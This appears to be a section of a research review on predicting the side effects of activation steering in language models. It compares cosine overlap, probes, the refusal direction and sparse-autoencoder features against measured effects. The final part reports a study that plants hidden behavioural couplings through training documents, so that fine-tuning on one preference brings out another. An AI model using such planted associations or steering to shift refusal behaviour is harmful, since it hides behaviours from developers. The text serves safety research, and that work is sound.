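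### How far geometry predicts side effects

The hypothesis assumes that overlap between directions predicts side effects well. Kozlowski and Boutyline's results for pairs of opposed adjectives support this assumption, but Ong and colleagues' results mostly don't. Across their 67 behaviours, the cosine between two directions explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. Rescaling the space before taking the cosine raised the Gemma figures to 22% and 23%, but lowered Qwen's.

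One reason overlap is an imperfect predictor of side effects is that the cosine between two directions is the same in either order, while the side effects can differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. For these pairs, the cosine must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects.

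A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction didn't predict changes in refusal either. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02, and overlap would need a clearly positive correlation to be a useful warning sign. This conflicts with the strong relation reported in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Differences in set-up could matter. That study used nine traits and only harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues used about 50 everyday behaviours and mostly prompts where refusing would make no sense. Either way, low overlap with the refusal direction is weak evidence that a steering vector is safe.

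Ong and colleagues got better predictions by treating the two behaviours differently. They predict the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot p_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering direction, $p_j$ is a linear probe that detects behaviour $j$ a few layers later, and $W$ is a matrix that estimates how the intervening layers transform an activation. Both $W$ and the probes are estimated from ordinary text without steering. Using separate vectors for steering and detection follows Garg and colleagues, who distinguish the direction a feature writes to from the probe that reads it.

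For behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between the new method's predicted side effects and the measured ones was 0.35 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.39 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.35 in Qwen. The correlations using plain cosine similarity were 0.15, 0.14 and 0.28. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the new method got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time.

That correlation is useful for deciding what to check, but repeated measurements would correlate at 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the pattern remains unexplained. The probes seem to be the main weakness. When Ong and colleagues fitted them to measured side effects instead of ordinary text, and used the activation shifts that steering actually caused, the correlation rose to 0.65–0.70. A probe that detects a behaviour in ordinary text may use a different direction from the one that controls the behaviour under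 steering.

### Predicting the side effects of individual features

Concept directions mix several things together, so individual features might behave more predictably. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the residual stream and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the total change in the model's output. Duan also measured whether each feature changed the output consistently across texts.

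For a small push, the expected change in a later feature $j$ is

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h) \cdot w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the direction of the added feature, $\alpha$ is the strength, and the gradient $\nabla \phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive at the current activation $h$. Again, what counts is the overlap between the push and what the later layers respond to. The gradient also changes with $h$, so the same push can have different side effects in different texts.

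Duan tried to predict both measures from statistics available before steering, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, which features tend to be active with it, and how directly it affects the output. These statistics predicted better than simpler ones, such as how often the feature is active. The predictive relation was strong in the two smallest models and in the 8B model but weak in Gemma 2 2B, so its strength doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

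Crowding, the predictor closest to the geometric idea behind the hypothesis, was the best predictor only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M, the direct effect on the output best predicted how widely a push spread. Duan then used the predictions to choose clean features for new texts. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia they were only more consistent, in Llama they only disturbed fewer other features, and in Gemma the benefit was partial.

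The four models also had different kinds of autoencoder, which could account for differences between them. Duan checked this in Llama by replacing an autoencoder with about 32,000 features with one that had 128,000. The side effects remained predictable, but choosing features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer became less reliable.

### Side effects learned from text

Some side effects come from associations in the training data. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such associations in Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. They trained each model on documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. This training alone didn't make the model express either preference.

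They then fine-tuned the model to prefer owls, and it began to prefer acacias too. Across three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared after the same fine-tuning without the documents. In the 9B model, fine-tuning on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't mention, such as a preference for cats, produced the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers.

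Hahm and colleagues could also produce the second behaviour without changing the weights again. When they told the 9B model to show the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, and they report that activation steering can bring it out as well. The links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired behaviours A and B and another paired B and C, fine-tuning on A produced C in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together.

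Training on the documents did not change the model's width, so the new side effects came entirely from what the model had learned. More capable models may learn more such associations, and a developer who checks only whether two directions overlap could miss them. Hahm and colleagues were able to prevent the second behaviour by training the model to unlearn it, but only because they already knew which behaviour to look for.
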